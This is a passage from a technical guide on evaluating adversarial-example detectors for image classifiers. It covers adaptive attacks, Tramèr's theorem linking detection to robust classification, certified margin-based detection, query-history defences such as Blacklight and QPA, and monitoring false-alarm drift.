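The evaluation by Shen and colleagues does less well on the budget check. When they raised the PGD budget from 8/255 to 75/255, the AUC fell only from 0.914 to 0.875 with the added terms, and from 0.922 to 0.880 with the method of Bryniarski and colleagues. At 75/255, an attacker can move every colour value by 29% of the full range. Shen and colleagues interpret the small drop as robustness, but the attack's search may equally have got stuck. They give a step size of 0.03 for their standard multi-step attacks, which is almost the whole 8/255 budget. If the adaptive attacks used the same step, they could hardly make fine adjustments at that budget. The paper also doesn't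 report how often the adaptive attacks changed the label, so readers can't calculate SR@5 from it.

A detection rate of 50% to 60% is therefore best read as an upper limit on what Falcon would achieve against a determined attacker.

### A verifier trained on informed attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, designed a detector specifically for informed attackers. Published in November 2026, it leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. It works as follows:

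1. For each label, find up to 256 internal features of the classifier that best separate genuine pictures from attacks posing as that label. These form the label's signature.
2. During training, keep generating attacks that fool the classifier, mislead the current verifier and resemble the signature of the false label.
3. Train the verifier to give the original label for these attacks, while staying close to the classifier's answers on ordinary pictures.
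4. In service, discard the signatures. Run both networks, and raise an alarm if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's label.

The score is

A(x) = 1 − p(ŷ | x)

where ŷ is the classifier's label for image x and p is the verifier's probability for that label. If the classifier answers "ship" and the verifier gives "ship" a probability of 0.15, the score is 0.85. Each label has its own threshold, which 5% of the calibration images with that label exceed.

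The tests used CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (somewhat larger pictures in ten classes). Every attack targeted the classifier and verifier together, and each test used 1,000 successful attacks. The table's last column shows the share of successful attacks that passed under the label-specific thresholds. These thresholds flagged between 5.1% and 5.6% of ordinary pictures, so the last two columns don't quite add up to 100%.

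| Dataset and attack | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms | Attacks that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 21.5% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 1.4% | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| SVHN, PGD | 24.8% | 41.7% | 56.9% |
| SVHN, Carlini-Wagner | 1.6% | 2.4% | 94.5% |
| STL-10, PGD | 29.0% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| STL-10, Carlini-Wagner | 47.2% | 62.0% | 37.6% |

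The PGD attacks had a budget of 8/255, as in training. Two other ℓ∞ attacks that the verifier had not trained on gave almost the same results. By comparison, when the researchers directly attacked each of four simpler detectors, including one based on Mahalanobis distance, none caught more than 2.4% of PGD attacks at a 5% false alarm rate.

The Carlini-Wagner attacks had an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 on all three datasets, which probably explains much of the uneven result. Spread evenly, that budget changes each colour value by about 14 steps out of 255 in a 32×32 picture, but by fewer than 5 in a 96×96 picture, the usual size in STL-10. The attackers could therefore change each value much more in the small pictures, so the high detection rate on STL-10 does not show that the verifier works better at higher resolution.

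The signatures made detection worse. Removing them raised the AUC for PGD on CIFAR-10 from 79.1% to 83.2% and lowered the share of attacks that passed from 57.2% to 51.1%. They did help the verifier label ordinary pictures more accurately. Detection depended mainly on training on informed attacks. In a single comparison, removing that training cut the AUC from 81.7% to 1.0%.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran more of these checks than most. They confirmed that between 96.4% and nearly 100% of attacks produced the attacker's chosen label and that all stayed within the budget. They did not report results for larger ℓ∞ budgets or query-only attacks. Their earlier *GraphRectify* (2026), which moves a detector from one classifier to another, also ends with attacks on both parts.

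The verifier would be of little use to the photo service on its own. At a 1% false alarm rate, it would raise 100,000 false alarms a day and still miss more than 70% of informed PGD attacks. Each test used only 2,000 ordinary pictures, which is too few to measure how it would do at a 0.024% false alarm rate.

No independent re-test of Falcon or the verifier seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although both teams have released their code. A re-test would be useful because the four detectors defeated in 2021 had attack success rates of 13% or less according to their own designers.

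### How much real attackers know

One objection to this kind of testing is that hardly any real attackers have the detector's weights. Evidence from content moderation supports this, since advertisers on two Chinese networks relied on noise, stickers and rotation. A detector that fails against an attacker with perfect knowledge might still stop every attacker it faces in practice.

But attackers may need to know only a detector's general method. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner attacked the random-parts detector through a substitute trained on different data, and 90% of the images also fooled the real system. Perturbations 15% larger raised this to 98%. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* reports similar results for detectors that rebuild a picture with an autoencoder and measure the error. The attacks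 worked whether or not the attacker's autoencoder was among those the defender used.

Attackers can also learn from the service's responses. Suppose a detector flags 90% of attempts, and a spammer uploads 22 variants of one picture. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one gets through would be 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. The outcomes are surely correlated, so the real chance is lower. But the spammer needs no gradients and can reuse any variant that passes.

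Testing against an attacker who has less than full knowledge of the detector is defensible when the team keeps the detector private, limits how many attempts one person can make, reveals little when an image is flagged, and can replace the detector quickly, and when a missed attack would do little harm. A moderation filter may meet these conditions. The team should then test with attacks developed on a substitute detector trained on other data, allow a realistic number of queries, and include the crude changes that its attackers prefer as well as faint perturbations. It should describe the result as protection against that attacker only.

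Testing only against attackers who don't know the detector is much harder to defend if the detector's code is public, or if it is a commercial product that attackers can buy and probe. It is also harder to defend if the detector protects a bank or a car, where one successful attack may do serious harm. Even a team with good reason to use this weaker test can use the stronger one to learn roughly how badly the detector would perform if its weights leaked.

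### The cost on large images

Each step of an adaptive attack runs the classifier and the detector and computes gradients through both. On a single graphics card, Bryniarski and colleagues' attacks took a few minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet. The steganalysis detector they attacked processed only one image a second, so they ran one of their two attack versions on it. At that speed, an attack of 100 steps on 1,000 images would take about 28 hours.

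Attacking full-size photographs takes far more computing time. Suppose a detector cuts a 12-megapixel photograph into 252 tiles, and each tile takes 10 milliseconds, including the gradient. One attack step then takes 2.5 seconds, 100 steps take about four minutes, and 1,000 photographs take 70 hours. Testing three attack objectives at three perturbation budgets would take 26 days on one GPU. A detector that rebuilds each picture with 1,000 runs of a diffusion model would take even longer to test.

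Researchers test fewer images to limit the computation. The paper on reconstruction-based detectors reports analysing relatively few per experiment for this reason. At the usual 95% confidence level, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 attacks, 10 points with 100, and 18 points with 30.

Small samples are less of a problem for measuring how often attacks succeed than for measuring false alarms. If 40 of 50 attacks get through, the true success rate is probably between 66% and 90%, which is enough to show that the detector has a problem. A good result is less conclusive, because even if none of 50 attacks gets through, the true rate for that attack could still be nearly 6%, and a better attack might succeed far more often. It therefore makes sense to spend limited computing time on strong, varied attacks against a few dozen photographs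 before running one weak attack on thousands. Measuring the false alarm rate requires no attacks, so the team can still use the full calibration and test sets for it.

If the main detector runs after resizing, the team can also do most of the search at 224×224 pixels, where each attack step takes little compute. It should then repeat the strongest attacks on a smaller number of full-size files, including compression, shrinking and cropping, because the attacker's perturbation must still work after all of that processing.

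## Comparing claims with proven limits

Adaptive tests can't rule out a stronger attack, but mathematical proofs offer two other checks. One theorem turns a claim about a detector into a claim about a classifier, which is easier to compare with known results. Other proofs guarantee that a detector flags every successful attack within a stated budget, but these detectors usually raise many false alarms.

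### Turning a detector into a classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that anyone with a detector robust at budget ε can build a classifier robust at ε/2.

Here, a classifier with a detector is "robust" on an image if it accepts the unaltered image and labels it correctly, and either flags or correctly labels every altered version within ε. A classifier without a detector is robust on an image if it correctly labels every altered version within ε.

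The new classifier handles an incoming image v, which may be an attack, as follows:

1. Run the original classifier and detector on v. If there is no alarm, return the label.
2. If there is an alarm, search all images within ε/2 of v for one that raises no alarm, and return the label of that image.
3. If no such image exists, guess.

Suppose the attacker started from an image x on which the original system is robust, and moved it by at most ε/2 to get v. If v raises no alarm, its label is correct, because v is within ε of x. If v does raise an alarm, the search must find an image that doesn't, because x itself raises no alarm and is within ε/2 of v. The search may find a different image, w, but w is at most ε/2 from v and therefore at most ε from x. Since w raises no alarm, its label must be correct. The new classifier therefore labels v correctly in both cases.

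For example, if the budget is 8/255, an attacker limited to half of it might change a colour value from 120 to 124. The search could then change it to 128, which is still within 8 steps of the original.

The same argument applies to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two of the three bits, the receiver gets something like 010 and knows that an error has occurred. If noise flips only one bit, the receiver can also correct it by choosing the nearer of 000 and 111. In Tramèr's construction, ordinary images correspond to 000 and 111, and flagged images correspond to the garbled messages.

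The new classifier is far too slow to use. Even if each colour value could change by at most one step, it would have to search up to 3^150,528 versions of a 224×224 picture. A gradient search would be faster but might not find the required image.

### Turning a classifier into a detector

The theorem also works in reverse. Given a classifier robust at ε/2, a detector can search within ε/2 of each incoming image and raise an alarm if any image there gets a different label from the incoming one. Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image x by up to ε to get v. For the usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, the midpoint between x and v is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly because it is within ε/2 of x. If the detector raises no alarm, v has the same label as the midpoint, so v's label is also correct.

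This direction lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The detector flags an ordinary image whenever a change of up to ε/2 could alter its label. The share of ordinary images that it accepts and labels correctly therefore falls to the classifier's robust accuracy, which is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every such change.

The highest published robust accuracy on ImageNet seems to be 71.0% at 4/255 under AutoAttack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached it in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* with AdvXL, a form of adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images with their correct labels. Their largest classifier has a billion parameters, was trained on a dataset of more than a billion images, and labels 83.9% of unaltered pictures correctly. A detector for 8/255 built from it would flag at least 12.9% of ordinary pictures, the ones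 it labels correctly but not robustly. On the photo service, that is about 1.3 million false alarms a day.

### Checking published claims

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier has 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The second is that a detector makes its classifier robust on 90% of images at 8/255. Experts would doubt the first claim at once, because the best comparable result at the time was about 79%. The second sounds more believable, but the theorem implies that if such a detector exists, so does a classifier like the one in the first claim.

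To apply this to published detectors, a reader can use the bound

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false alarm rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's ordinary error rate)

One CIFAR-10 detector had a false alarm rate of 20%, missed at most 19% of attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 4, and protected a classifier with a 5% error rate. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives the robust accuracy implied by the theorem, which means that a classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2. The best known classifier reached 10% at that budget.

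Tramèr checked 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied that classifiers could be far more robust than any known at the time. Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, and the few that tested adaptive attacks probably used weak ones. One paper allowed changes to handwritten digits so large that an attacker could have turned one digit into another.

Classifiers have improved since then, so some of these claims now look less extreme:

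| Detector | Robust accuracy the claim implies | Best classifier in Tramèr's comparison | Best classifier now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis distance, CIFAR-10 | 81% at 10/255 | 59% | At most 73.7% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, ImageNet | 76% at 5/255 | 30% | At most 71.0% |
| Ma and Liu's detector, ImageNet | 68% at 1/255 | 55% | At least 71.0% |
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | 67% at ℓ2 0.5 | 54% | At least 70.4% |

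The last column uses the fact that robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. The best CIFAR-10 figure on RobustBench is 73.71% at 8/255, so the best at 10/255 can't be higher. The ImageNet figures come from AdvXL, which reached 70.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 2 and must do at least as well at 0.5. These classifier figures can also be too high. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model that scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, until another attack lowered that to 73.10%.

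Feature squeezing's claim now passes the check because it implies nothing extraordinary, but a claim can pass and still be false. Attackers who know about the defense evade it almost every time. AdvXL also needed vast amounts of data, while feature squeezing learns only a threshold.

Tramèr argues that even a slow robust classifier would be surprising, because robustness seems to be limited more by data than by computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but does much worse on new ones. The construction uses no extra training data, so it would overcome this apparent data limit. Tramèr admits that nobody has proved that more computing time can't help.

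### What near-perfect detection at 3/255 would imply

VoteAlign caught 99.97% of standard PGD attacks at 3/255, with a false alarm rate of 0.027%. If those rates held against informed attackers, the bound would subtract only about 0.06 percentage points from the protected classifier's ordinary accuracy. The theorem would then give a classifier almost as accurate under attack at 1.5/255 as on ordinary pictures.

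AdvXL's accuracy at 1.5/255 must be between its 71.0% at 4/255 and its 83.9% on unaltered pictures. The CLIP model that VoteAlign protects was right on at least 61% of the test pictures, since that share of the attacks turned a right answer into a wrong one. The implied classifier might therefore be less accurate than AdvXL. But it would have reached this robustness without adversarial training of CLIP, using only three small heads and a support vector machine trained on a few thousand attacked pictures.

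Starting with a more accurate classifier makes the claim more extreme. The best ordinary ImageNet classifier in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has 91.0% accuracy. A detector with VoteAlign's error rates on that classifier would imply about 90.9% robust accuracy at 1.5/255, seven points above the most that AdvXL could achieve. The 30 ImageNet classifiers that Bunzel took from RobustBench average 46.7% robust accuracy at 4/255, and are 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary classifiers of the same or similar design. It is much more likely that informed attackers could often get past VoteAlign.

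In adaptive tests at 8/255, Falcon caught 60.5% of the strongest PGD attacks and missed 39.5%, with 5% false alarms. ResNet-50 mislabels about 24% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, so by the same arithmetic, the implied robust accuracy at 4/255 is at least 100 − 5 − 39.5 − 24 = 31.5%. Many existing classifiers do better than that, so Falcon's result is plausible.

At 75/255, Falcon's AUC was still 0.875. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, Falcon would catch about 49% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. That would imply about 20% robust accuracy at 37.5/255, where an attacker can change every colour value by 15% of the full range. The ImageNet classifiers in Tramèr's comparison reached only 5% at 13/255. This gap makes it more likely that the attack's search got stuck at 75/255.

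None of these comparisons use images as large as a phone photograph. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) notes that a fixed ℓ∞ budget gives the attacker more power at higher resolution. Wang and colleagues report that one of that paper's classifiers still improved from 57.7% to 59.4% at 4/255 when the test images grew from 224 to 320 pixels across. AdvXL's final training stage used 336 pixels. There seems to be no robust classifier for 12-megapixel images to compare with a detector that runs at that size.

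### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only to detectors that withstand every possible attack within the budget. A detector that stops attackers who don't know about it implies nothing about robust classifiers, so VoteAlign's measured results don't conflict with the theorem and may be accurate for the attacks tested.

The theorem also counts evading images that no attacker could find. A defender might exploit this by keeping the detector's weights secret or choosing some of its settings with a secret key, though the secret may not survive repeated queries and attacks on substitute detectors. Tramèr leaves open whether random choices at test time can improve robustness, and warns that such defences are notoriously hard to evaluate.

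The proof also doesn't account for computing time. A fast robust detector might exist even if every equally robust classifier is slow, and Tramèr thinks an efficient version of the construction that turns a detector into a classifier is implausible.

The theorem also doesn't cover patches, because its proof adds two distances together. If v differs from x by one patch, and w differs from v by another patch in a different corner, then w and x differ by two patches, which exceeds an attack budget of one patch.

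The factor of two matches the best results for certified systems, whose robustness is proven. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr compared a classifier with 39% certified accuracy at 4/255 and a detector that achieved 37% at 8/255. With both perturbation limits doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. This fast detector came close to the theoretical construction without the infeasible search.

### Why an attacked image stays near a boundary

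Certified detection means a proof covers every successful attack within the budget, including those nobody has invented yet. Zhang and colleagues base their version on two quantities.

The margin, q, is the classifier's highest score minus its second-highest. If the scores for "stop sign", "speed limit" and "billboard" are 5, 3 and 1, the margin is 2. A margin of zero means the image is on a boundary between two labels.

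The Lipschitz constant, L, limits how fast the scores can change. If an image changes by an ℓ2 distance d, the whole list of scores changes by a Euclidean distance of at most L·d.

Suppose an attack changes the image x, with label A, into v, with label B. Before the attack, A's score was ahead of B's by at least q(x). Afterwards, B's score is ahead of A's by at least q(v). The fall in A's score plus the rise in B's must therefore be at least q(x) + q(v). Two changes with a combined Euclidean size of s can add up to at most √2·s, which happens when they are equal. If the attack stays within budget ε, s is at most L·ε, so

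q(x) + q(v) ≤ √2·L·ε

With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.71. An attack on an image with a margin of 0.5 can therefore reach a margin of at most 0.21, and no attack can succeed on an image with a margin of 0.8.

In deployment, the detector receives only v, so it can't calculate q(x). But q(x) is never negative, so q(v) can't exceed √2·L·ε. If the detector flags every image with a margin up to that value, it catches every successful attack within the budget, but it also flags every ordinary image with such a margin.

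### Full, conditional and empirical protection

Full certification requires a reliable value of L for the whole network. Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on SortNet, a network built so that L is 1. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 10.5% of ordinary pictures at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 58.5% at 0.5.

They also used SortNet's own certified radius, the distance within which its label provably can't change, and flagged pictures whose radius was below ε. By the definitions above, this should flag the same pictures as testing for a margin below √2·L·ε, but its false alarm rate at 0.3 was 59.0%, almost twice as high. A different constant in SortNet's radius could explain the gap, so it is worth checking which constant the network's design supports before relying on the lower figure.

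For ordinary pretrained classifiers, calculated limits on L are so high that the rule would be useless. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate a local value, L′, separately for each picture. Their simpler detector runs a ten-step attack on the incoming picture z, within the same budget ε, to get z′. It then raises an alarm if

q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2·L′·ε, where L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2·ε)

Both margins refer to z's label, so q(z′) is negative if the label has changed. Substituting L′ into the first expression gives q(z′) ≤ 0. This means the detector itself attacks each picture and flags it if the label changes.

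This is close to Tramèr's construction of a detector from a classifier, with a search radius of ε instead of ε/2. A perfect search would catch every successful attack, because the original picture lies within ε and has a different label, but a ten-step search can miss that picture. With the wider radius, an ordinary picture causes a false alarm whenever the search can change its label, so the false alarm rate closely follows the classifier's vulnerability.

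A second version also moves the picture towards a nearby point with a larger margin, called the local centroid, and measures the distance. Pictures near a boundary tend to move further. By similar algebra, this version flags every picture that the simpler one would flag from the same z′.

Protection is conditional when the proof covers an attack only if L′ is high enough. Testers can check this because they have the original picture, which a service lacks. The certified share therefore applies only to the attacks in a test and can't be used to identify which uploads the proof covers. If the detector catches an attack that doesn't meet the condition, the protection is only empirical, as it is with any other detector.

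The results for the local-centroid version and for full certification were:

| Classifier and ℓ2 budget | Attacks caught | Attacks covered by the proof | False alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SortNet, CIFAR-10, 0.5 (full) | 100% | 100% | 58.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 100% | 75.0% | 29.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 100% | 78.8% | 93.6% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, 0.1 | 100% | 63.0% | 3.6% |
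| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, 1.0 | 99.3% | 77.5% | 26.6% |

Zhang and colleagues used two ordinary classifiers, VGG16 and ViT-B/16, without retraining them, and tested only BIM attacks on them. The ImageNet test used 500 pictures, so the 3.6% false-alarm rate means about 18 false alarms, and the true rate could be from about 2% to 6%. Even a 3.6% rate would give the photo service 360,000 false alarms a day.

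### How small a budget of 0.1 is

Zhang and colleagues measure colour values from 0 to 1. A 224×224 picture has 150,528 of these values, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 spread evenly changes each by 0.1/√150,528, or 0.00026. That is 0.07 of one brightness step, and rounding would erase it when the picture is saved as an ordinary image file. An attack that stays within the budget after rounding can change at most 650 values by one step each, fewer than one in 200. An attack that changes every value by 3/255 has an ℓ2 size 46 times the budget.

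Such small changes seldom fool a classifier. In a separate ImageNet test at this budget, BIM changed the label of only 4.7% of pictures. An attack designed to evade the detector by maximizing the wrong label's margin changed the label of 14.1%. The simpler detector caught 87.4% of those successful attacks, and the local-centroid version caught 99.0%. The attacker therefore fooled the classifier and evaded detection on 1.8% of all pictures with the simpler detector and 0.1% with the local-centroid version. An attacker might do better by looking for images where the defender's ten-step search gets stuck.

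The informed attack also reduced the share of attacks the proof covered, from 76.4% to 9.0% for the simpler detector on CIFAR-10 at 0.1. A more thorough estimate of L′ raised the share to 98.0% but took more than twice as long per picture.

Larger budgets quickly become impractical on ordinary classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the informed attack with a budget of 0.5 changed the label of 98.5% of pictures, so the 93.6% false-alarm rate on ordinary pictures is unsurprising. An ℓ∞ version also performed poorly, with 80% false alarms at 1.5/255 and 90.5% at 2/255.

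Adversarial training helps because it leaves fewer pictures close to a boundary. With an adversarially trained VGG16, the local-centroid version's false alarm rate at 0.5 fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, and the detector still caught 99.6% of PGD attacks. But one attraction of a detector is that it can be added without changing the classifier, and adversarial training gives that up. Bunzel found that CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist attacks at this budget are on average 3.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary classifiers of the same or similar design.

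The extra searches also take time. On one graphics card, the simpler detector took 0.19 seconds per ImageNet picture and the local-centroid version took 0.42 seconds. Both exceed the tens of milliseconds that Zhang and colleagues allow for driving. The photo service would need about 49 such cards to run the local-centroid version on every upload.

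## Running the detector in service

Once a detector is running, its operators have to decide how to respond to each alarm and check that the false alarm rate stays where they set it. They also have a history of earlier uploads, which most laboratory tests lack. That history can expose an attacker who is still experimenting.

### What follows an alarm

A service can refuse the image, send it to a human reviewer, ask for a second proof of identity, or bring a vehicle to a safe stop. Each of these tells an attacker something about the detector:

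| Response | What the attacker learns | How to reveal less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | Immediately, that this image raised an alarm | Give the same message as for a damaged file |
| Human review | Later, whether a reviewer accepted the image | Delay some unflagged images too |
| Second identity check | Immediately, that something looked suspicious | Ask some unflagged users as well |
| Safe stop | Immediately, but each trial needs a drive | Limit access to test vehicles |

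Shen and colleagues give an example of a refusal message that reads only "invalid input". The wording is vague, but an attacker can upload the unaltered original to check whether the file was the problem.

Even a yes-or-no answer is useful to an attacker who can query the detector repeatedly. Suppose one version of a picture passes and a more heavily altered version raises an alarm. By testing versions in between, the attacker can halve the range in which alarms begin with each answer, so ten answers can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

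In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) suggest sometimes delaying an account's ban until after a random number of further uploads, to hide when the attack was detected. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) prefer to refuse each flagged picture and leave the account open, because false alarms would get honest users banned and banned attackers can open new accounts. They also considered giving attackers misleading answers, but that requires more computation and record-keeping.

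A service can also let the attack continue and observe it. *SEA* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2023) analyses the log of an attacker's queries and summarises the attack's behaviour in a small matrix that services can share. The system recognised an attack's second appearance more than 90% of the time. It also revealed that two attacks in a widely used software library sent over 50% duplicate queries. But the service has to store what users upload, which takes up space and reduces privacy. The approach also suits only services where a temporary success does no harm. For example, a moderation service could show the picture only to its uploader, but a bank can't let an impostor in.

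### Catching attackers while they experiment

An attacker without the classifier's weights can estimate the gradient by sending many copies of a picture with slightly different noise and using the classifier's answers to choose a promising direction. The attacker then changes the picture in that direction and repeats the process. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of six such attacks on undefended ImageNet classifiers, in which the average number of queries ranged from 346 to 15,425 depending on the attack. A service that keeps a record of recent uploads can look for these near-copies.

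Chen and colleagues built the first detector of this kind. A small network turns each picture into 256 numbers, and the detector measures the average distance to the 50 most similar pictures from the same account. If the distance is too small, the service closes the account and clears its history. On CIFAR-10, one attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms, or one every 51 queries, which is the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier pictures. The attack still succeeded every time, but the attacker would have needed almost 300 accounts.

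Blacklight compares each picture with recent uploads from all accounts, so switching accounts doesn't help. It works as follows:

1. Round every colour value down to a multiple of 50, so that 120 and 123 both become 100.
2. Write the values as one long list and take every run of 50 neighbouring values (20 for CIFAR-10).
3. Turn each run into a short code with a one-way hash function and a secret number, so an attacker can't predict the codes.
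4. Sort the codes and keep 50 from one end of the list as the picture's fingerprint.
5. Flag the picture if more than 25 of its codes match those of any earlier picture.

Small changes leave most runs the same after rounding, so near-copies share most of their codes. At 32 bytes per code, a fingerprint takes 1,600 bytes, and fingerprints for the photo service's ten million daily uploads would take 16 gigabytes. Blacklight can delete the fingerprints and change the secret number every day.

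On ImageNet, Blacklight raised its first alarm after an average of two to seven queries for four attacks and 48 for a slower one. When it refused every flagged picture, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. Its false alarm rate was below 0.1% on benchmark pictures. An attacker could stop after each refusal and resume after the daily reset, but on CIFAR-10 the fastest such attack would have taken about three years.

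### Adaptive attacks and honest near-copies

A later attack called OARS tracks which queries the detector refuses to work out how different its queries must be to avoid a match, then adjusts its search accordingly. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested OARS against Blacklight, a similar detector called PIHA, and their own detector, QPA.

QPA links each new picture to the most similar earlier one, gradually building networks of related pictures. It adds up the similarities in each network, flags unusually high totals, and uses a small neural network to check whether the pattern of links resembles an attack. Even if an attacker keeps every pair of pictures below the matching threshold, the pictures can still form a large, tightly connected network.

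The ImageNet columns below are averages over six attacks. For the video column, the researchers treated each frame of 100 face videos as a separate upload and repeated this ten times.

| Detector | False alarms, ImageNet | False alarms, video frames | OARS attacks that succeeded, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blacklight | 0.13% | 31.68% | 69% |
| PIHA | 0.08% | 23.66% | 85% |
| QPA | 0.02% | 0.23% | 0% |

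QPA did less well on CIFAR-10, where two of the OARS attacks succeeded 18% and 20% of the time. Some of these attacks needed fewer than ten queries, but QPA examines only networks of more than 15 pictures. OARS was also designed for detectors that match individual pictures, so an attack aimed at QPA's networks might succeed more often.

Honest users also send near-copies, such as bursts of photographs or several edits of one picture. Suppose 5% of the photo service's uploads are near-copies and cause false alarms at the same rate as the video frames. Blacklight would raise about 158,000 false alarms a day on these uploads alone. QPA would raise about 1,150 on them and roughly 1,400 on the rest, slightly more than three reviewers can handle. Video frames are an extreme case because they resemble each other more than most edits do.

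If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same file, an attacker learns nothing by sending an exact copy, so the service can return the stored answer without raising an alarm. This prevents false alarms from memes that people repost unchanged, but not from copies that an app has recompressed.

Every threshold involves a trade-off between catching near-copies and avoiding false alarms for honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tested Blacklight and PIHA with up to a million ordinary images. Catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and the trade-off got worse as the attacker added stronger noise to each query. Stronger noise also makes the attacker's gradient estimates less accurate, so evasion usually takes extra queries.

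### The order of the answers

Some detectors examine how an attacker's queries change from one to the next. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the angle between successive changes. Suppose an attacker adds independent noise u₁, u₂ and u₃, each of length ℓ, to the same picture. In a space with thousands of dimensions, independent random directions are almost at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between the two changes is

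(u₂ − u₁)·(u₃ − u₂) / (√2ℓ × √2ℓ) ≈ −ℓ² / 2ℓ² = −0.5

Unrelated pictures give widely scattered values, but the values from one common attack clustered at −0.5 and ±1. A small network trained on these patterns detected at least 99.4% of attack sequences on ImageNet. On a busy service, other people's uploads arrive between an attacker's queries, so the method probably has to track each account separately. It would then be less effective against an attacker who spreads queries over many accounts.

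Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, combine fingerprints with the order of the classifier's confidence scores. An attacker chooses each query in light of earlier answers, so the confidence tends to follow a trend. With their ImageNet settings, the method works as follows:

1. Shift the colour values by a secret amount and round them to steps of 80, with some random rounding up.
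2. Compare 75 randomly chosen runs of values with runs from earlier pictures. If more than seven match, group the picture with those it resembles.
3. Once a group has 15 pictures, list the classifier's confidence in the first picture's label for every picture, in order of arrival.
4. Use the Ljung–Box test to check whether each score depends on earlier ones, and raise an alarm if the p-value is below 0.025.

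If the test compares only neighbouring scores, its statistic is

Q = n(n + 2)r² / (n − 1)

where n is the number of pictures and r is the correlation between each score and the next. For 15 pictures, a correlation of 0.6 gives Q = 6.6 and a p-value of about 0.01, which raises an alarm. A correlation of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.39, which does not.

Lee and colleagues tested 100 sequences of each of four kinds, with 50 pictures in each sequence. The numbers flagged at ImageNet size were:

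| Sequence | Blacklight, usual settings | Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | Lee and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack queries | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One picture with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 96 | 0 | 0 |

The detector raised no false alarms on 100 camera sequences, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. By design, the test also flags roughly 2.5% of groups whose scores are in random order. Harmless edits may be harder to tell from attacks than any of these sequences, because someone who brightens a photograph step by step could produce a steady trend in confidence, as an attacker does.

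The paper's main test mixed attack queries with ordinary pictures and shuffled camera stills. The paper reports a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 6% on ImageNet, but defines both as shares of the flagged queries. Those shares can't total more than 100%, so the 6% can't be used as a false alarm rate.

OARS never succeeded against the fingerprint step in tests on 20 pictures from each dataset. In contrast, two versions of it beat Blacklight on 35% and 55% of ImageNet pictures. The tests did not include the confidence step, which an attacker might try to evade by disguising the trend.

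### Attacks that need no queries

An attacker who prepares an image on a substitute model can upload it just once, leaving no earlier near-copies for a query-history detector to match. Chen and colleagues and Shen and colleagues point out that these detectors therefore miss such attacks completely. If the substitute is good, a few queries may be enough. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated attackers who could estimate gradients perfectly and needed only about three queries on average with PGD. Blacklight detected 81% of these attacks.

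Query history therefore can't replace a detector that examines each image by itself. It is most useful for making trial and error harder, including against that detector. The photo service could run both within its false alarm budget.

### Watching for drift

A threshold that was right at launch may become wrong when users change phones or the app starts compressing pictures differently. A practical monitoring routine has four parts:

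1. Count alarms every day, both in total and by image source, such as app version, camera model and type of picture.
2. Have reviewers check a random sample of unflagged images.
3. Send a fixed set of known attacks through the whole system.
4. Before changing the app, image library or classifier, run stored files through the old and new versions and compare the scores.

Suppose a service receives one million images a day and has a false alarm rate of exactly 0.1%. It should expect 1,000 alarms a day, since real attacks add very few. If images are independent, the standard deviation is

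√(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 32

On about 95% of days, the count will be between 938 and 1,062. By chance, it would exceed a warning limit of 1,095 alarms, three standard deviations above the average, about once in two years.

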